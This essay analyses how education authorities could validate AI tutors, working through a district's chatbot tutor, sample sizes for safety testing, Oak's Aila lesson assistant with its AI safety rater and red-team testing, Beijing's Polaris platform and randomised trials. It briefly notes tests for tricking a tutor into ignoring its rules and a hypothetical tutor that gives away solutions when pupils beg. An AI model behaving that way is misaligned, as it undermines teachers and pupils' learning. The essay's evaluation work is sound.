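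In his May 2026 slides, Miao gives ten criteria for validation. Most expand on the guidance, but two go well beyond section 4.3: the provider's intended business model and the tool's impact on teachers' rights and human agency. He also names climate-friendly AI among his principles, but none of the ten criteria covers environmental impact.

### A chatbot tutor for 12-year-olds

Suppose a company offers a school district a chatbot tutor in maths and science for 12-year-olds, built on another firm's general-purpose model. The district's 2,000 pupils of that age would use it in class and at home. The table shows how the tutor would be assessed against Miao's ten criteria and then against the guidance's test of educational value.

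| Check | Evidence the district needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Results of attempts to break in or trick the tutor into ignoring its rules | Outside security testers |
| Bias | Answers to the same question from pupils with different names, dialects or backgrounds | A university or public testing centre |
| Accuracy | Error rate on questions from the district's own curriculum | Subject teachers who mark a sample |
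| Accountability for data | A contract that names who answers for a leak and who owns pupils' work | The company and the district's lawyers |
| Explainability | The tutor's instructions, and records that let a teacher reconstruct a conversation | The company |
| Language and culture | A breakdown of the training data, and sessions with local pupils | The model's developer and local teachers |
| Age and ability | Supervised sessions that include weak readers and disabled pupils | Teachers and special-needs staff |
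| Use of pupils' data | A full account of what the company collects, keeps, shares and trains on | The company, with a check by the data protection authority |
| Business model | How the company earns money, and the price after any free period | The company |
| Teachers' rights and human agency | Effects on workload, on the monitoring of staff and on who decides marks | Teachers and their union |
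| Educational value | A randomised trial with similar pupils | Independent researchers |

The district can produce perhaps a third of this itself. It depends on the model's developer for the training data but has no contract with that developer, and the big providers have resisted outside review.

Explainability is the hardest criterion to apply literally. Nobody can fully trace why a large model produced one hint rather than another, so no chatbot on the market would pass a strict test. A workable test would require the company to show what instructions it gave the model and keep records that a teacher can inspect.

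The age check could also make AI tutors less useful. An OECD blog post from January 2026 argues that AI for younger learners should have strong filters and never pretend to be a friend. It also rules out emotional profiling and long-term memory. But without long-term memory, a tutor has no record that a pupil got stuck on fractions last week. A sensible compromise would let it keep a list of topics and mistakes, but nothing about the pupil's feelings or family, and have the company delete the list at the end of the year.

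These pupils are also a year below the guidance's minimum age for independent conversations with general-purpose tools. It is debatable whether that limit covers a purpose-built tutor, so a careful district would start with supervised use in class.

Suppose the tutor does well on most checks, but it gives away whole solutions when a pupil begs, and the contract lets the company train on pupils' conversations. The district should refuse it for now. If the company rewrites the clause and stops the tutor from giving away solutions, the testers repeat the affected checks and the district approves one term of classroom use. The district should state in writing beforehand what would end the approval, such as any reply that encourages self-harm, so that it doesn't have to argue about the threshold during an incident.

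### Testing a tool whose answers vary

Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* that generative AI tends to answer the same question differently each time, which makes its outputs harder to test. A tester therefore has to ask each question more than once.

If testers hold 300 randomly chosen conversations with the tutor and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A tutor that fails in 1% of conversations would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. If each of the 2,000 pupils has five conversations a week, a 1% failure rate means 100 harmful conversations every week. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

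No district has the staff to read 30,000 conversations, so another AI system would have to score most of them. Clark and colleagues at Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials for schools in England, built Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers plan lessons. A separate AI agent rates each part of a lesson as safe, in need of guidance for the teacher, or toxic. Its decisions are not always consistent, so the team made it oversensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless lessons.

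Before Aila launched in September 2024, the team compared the agent's ratings of existing lessons with those of human experts, and tried to provoke the tool into producing harmful output. After the launch, they ran tests on the 45,000 lessons that users had made and on more than 1,000 that Aila had generated without a teacher's input.

The retests often gave different ratings from the original ones. For example, the agent might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" based on the title alone, but only advise the teacher to take care when shown the finished lesson, which covered religious and ethical views of such weapons for pupils of 15 or 16. To get representative results, the team had to feed it lessons piece by piece, as in real use. The lessons made without teachers were also tamer than real ones, because users steer the tool away from the curriculum, and twelve-year-olds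 will presumably steer a tutor further from it.

Aila also has a protection that the tutor lacks, since a teacher is meant to read everything before pupils see it.

### Who does the checking

Miao and Holmes leave much of the validation to schools and universities, although UNESCO's summary of the guidance calls these institutions "largely unprepared to validate the tools". UNESCO attributes this to the lack of national regulations, but that is only part of the problem, because a law would not give a primary school someone to test a tool's security.

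Teachers can do some of the validation. In the slides on the teachers' framework, Miao puts "pedagogical validation of AI" at the first level, which is meant for every teacher. It is reasonable to expect teachers to judge whether a hint helps a child think, but that won't help them find out where the company stores voice recordings.

The United Kingdom has put more of the burden on developers. In January 2025 the Department for Education published product safety expectations for generative AI in schools, including filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. When Clark and colleagues wrote, these were guidance, and each organisation decided how to meet them and whether to evaluate the result. Oak also tested its own product, but it published its code and generated lessons, so others can repeat part of the work.

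Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024), in *Time for a Pause*, want American states to set up an independent public body to approve the teaching methods and programming of every digital product before a school uses it, and periodically afterwards. They want schools to stop adopting AI until the rules exist. They argue that once a school's procedures depend on AI, removing it means dismantling those procedures. They would also ban tools whose workings regulators can't inspect, unless the regulators accept that no other technology would serve the purpose. That would rule out nearly every AI tutor built on a commercial model. The independent body is the better part of the proposal, and a state could create it without the ban.

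#### Beijing's test platform

Miao cites a working example, PolarisEDU, which he describes as a sandbox for educational language models in Beijing. A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers and officials can try out a system before wide use. PolarisEDU appears to be the "Polaris" evaluation platform that, according to TAL Education Group's *The first foundational education large-scale model closely aligned with the new curriculum*, Beijing Normal University announced in July 2025.

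At the same event the university announced a school model that it had developed with TAL Education Group, a tutoring company. The university's user manual confirms the partnership and describes a system that solves problems, marks work, answers questions, sets exercises and drafts lesson plans. TAL said that more than 60 Beijing schools had tried it. The university therefore builds a model for schools while running a platform for judging such models, and Miao is a professor there, on leave. This isn't evidence of favouritism, but a rival company would want to know who sets the test questions. Neither TAL's announcement nor Miao's slides include test questions, pass marks or results, so Polaris can't yet count as evidence that validation works.

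Other Chinese researchers have published tests of this kind. In *EduEval*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that several openly available models beat commercial ones on complex educational reasoning. Giving the models a few worked examples first helped more on some kinds of task than others, so a single overall score would hide these differences. Ye, Zhou and colleagues complain that existing tests put too much weight on correct answers. Their concern is fair, because an AI tutor that solves equations correctly might still be bad at teaching a 12-year-old to solve them.

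Miao also refers to "a technical standard for educational LLMs" (large language models) without naming it. He may mean the World Digital Education Alliance's *教育大模型 总体参考框架* (2025), a reference framework on a website hosted by Beijing Normal University. The framework divides an educational AI system into five layers, from computing hardware up to classroom applications, and safety, ethics, privacy and governance apply to every layer. It is meant for developers and leaves detailed standards for later.

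Some of the uses they list would alarm a teachers' union, including AI that evaluates teachers' performance and professional conduct, and AI that monitors pupils' emotions. The data could include brain waves, heart rate and facial expressions, subject to rules on safety and privacy. A product could fit this framework and still fail Miao's criterion on teachers' rights.

Beijing's work plan for AI in education relies on technical tests, guidelines and public supervision to prevent ethical and ideological risks as well as lazy thinking. In November 2026 a new alliance started work there to test AI in educational settings, turn the results into products and spread their use, according to Shi Jiansong's *“人工智能+教育”的北京方案亮相* (2026). Because the alliance also develops and promotes products, it has a clear incentive to approve what it tests.

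### What evidence of educational value looks like

Most pupils improve over a year anyway, so rising scores don't show that an AI tutor works. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which pupils use the tool. The two groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them probably comes from the tool.

Williamson and colleagues reviewed the research on AI in education in 2024 and found modest gains on quizzes and tests, but the results were often ambiguous and the studies tended to lack scale and independence. They found little convincing evidence for chatbot tutors in particular. The models behind such tutors have improved a great deal since then, so the review is better evidence of the weakness of the research than of what a tutor can do today.

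A trial for the district should compare the tutor with what pupils would otherwise use, such as ordinary practice software, because a gain over using nothing may not justify the price. Pupils should sit the final test without the tutor, since they may have earned good homework marks only because the chatbot did the work. The researchers also need to record how much each pupil used the tutor. If hardly any pupils used it, a finding of no difference is weak evidence about whether it teaches well.

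The best argument for making educational value part of validation is that an AI tutor could pass every other check, including those for safety and accuracy, and still leave pupils worse off. Pupils who rely on a tutor may practise less themselves. In a study that the OECD cited, pupils who had used AI went on to do up to 17% worse than peers who had never had it.

The district has enough pupils to run such a trial itself. With 1,000 pupils using the tutor and 1,000 not, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely pupils' scores spread. The trial would be somewhat less precise if the district assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils. With individual assignment, it might miss a small benefit but would very probably detect a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the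 40th percentile.

### Why an approval runs out

In an August 2023 article for Euronews, Stefania Giannini compared the checks on AI tools with those on textbooks. She argues that in most countries, a generative AI tool reaches the classroom with much less time and paperwork than a new textbook. Evaluators usually check a textbook's accuracy, suitability for the age group, teaching approach and cultural fit, including bias.

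The comparison with textbooks works as a complaint about double standards but is less useful as a model for validating AI tools. Some countries, including England, have no state approval of textbooks, and Giannini's list of checks doesn't include a measured effect on learning. Miao and Holmes therefore set a stricter standard for chatbots in that respect than ministries set for textbooks.

Unlike a textbook, an AI tutor can also change after approval. Its provider can replace the underlying model overnight, or change its hidden instructions or filters, without changing the product's name. Even an unchanged model goes out of date. Clark and colleagues had trouble with lessons on events that happened after their model was trained, such as the 2024 American election.

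The district could require developers to report every significant change to the tutor, and could then rerun a set of test conversations each time. Some of these conversations should stay secret, or developers will tune the tutor to pass them. Staying on the old version for long is a poor alternative, because the new one is often better.

For similar reasons, approval in one place doesn't transfer well to another. Security findings should hold wherever the company runs the same software. But a good result from teacher-led maths lessons in one country is weak evidence of how well a tool will work for homework done in another language without a teacher.

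### Cost, delay and small states

Validation takes money and time. A proper trial can take a school year, and by the end the provider may have replaced the tool. The OECD post warns that treating digital safety as an absolute leads to "paralysis", with schools doing little with generative AI. A pupil with no physics teacher loses out when a school makes so little use of it.

The checks could be matched to the risk, as the guidance proposes, and done in stages. Security, data and harmful content need checking before any child logs on, while evidence on learning can come from a limited first year of use in which the district is free to stop using the tool.

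Validation is harder for small states, because a country with a few dozen schools can't staff a testing laboratory and a large provider has little reason to answer its questions. Shared testing would help these states most. Several countries could pay one centre to check security, data handling and general safety, and each could then test only the language and the fit with its curriculum. Many countries already rely on the World Health Organization's assessments of drugs and vaccines in a similar way. Oak's published lessons are a small start for AI in schools.

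Shared testing has a political weakness because the country that pays for the centre may also choose the criteria. Beijing tests for ideological risk, and other governments would not want to accept its verdict on that along with the security results. The centre should therefore publish its evidence for each check separately and leave the decision to each country.

The statement that ministers or delegates from 23 countries adopted in September 2026 deals with some of these costs. Mu reports that they want auditable systems and evaluations that take account of users' languages, abilities and actual circumstances. They also aim to assess the full cost of a system before adopting it, including internet connections, devices, local adaptation, teacher training and exchange-rate risk, which matters to a poor country that pays its subscription in dollars.

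They also count the cost of leaving a system. This matters for their promise to stop using systems when necessary, because a ministry that can't afford to move its pupils' records and retrain its teachers will probably keep a tool that has failed. Data portability, another of their conditions, lowers that cost, but a ministry has to write it into the contract before signing. Mu's summary mentions no deadline or shared testing body.
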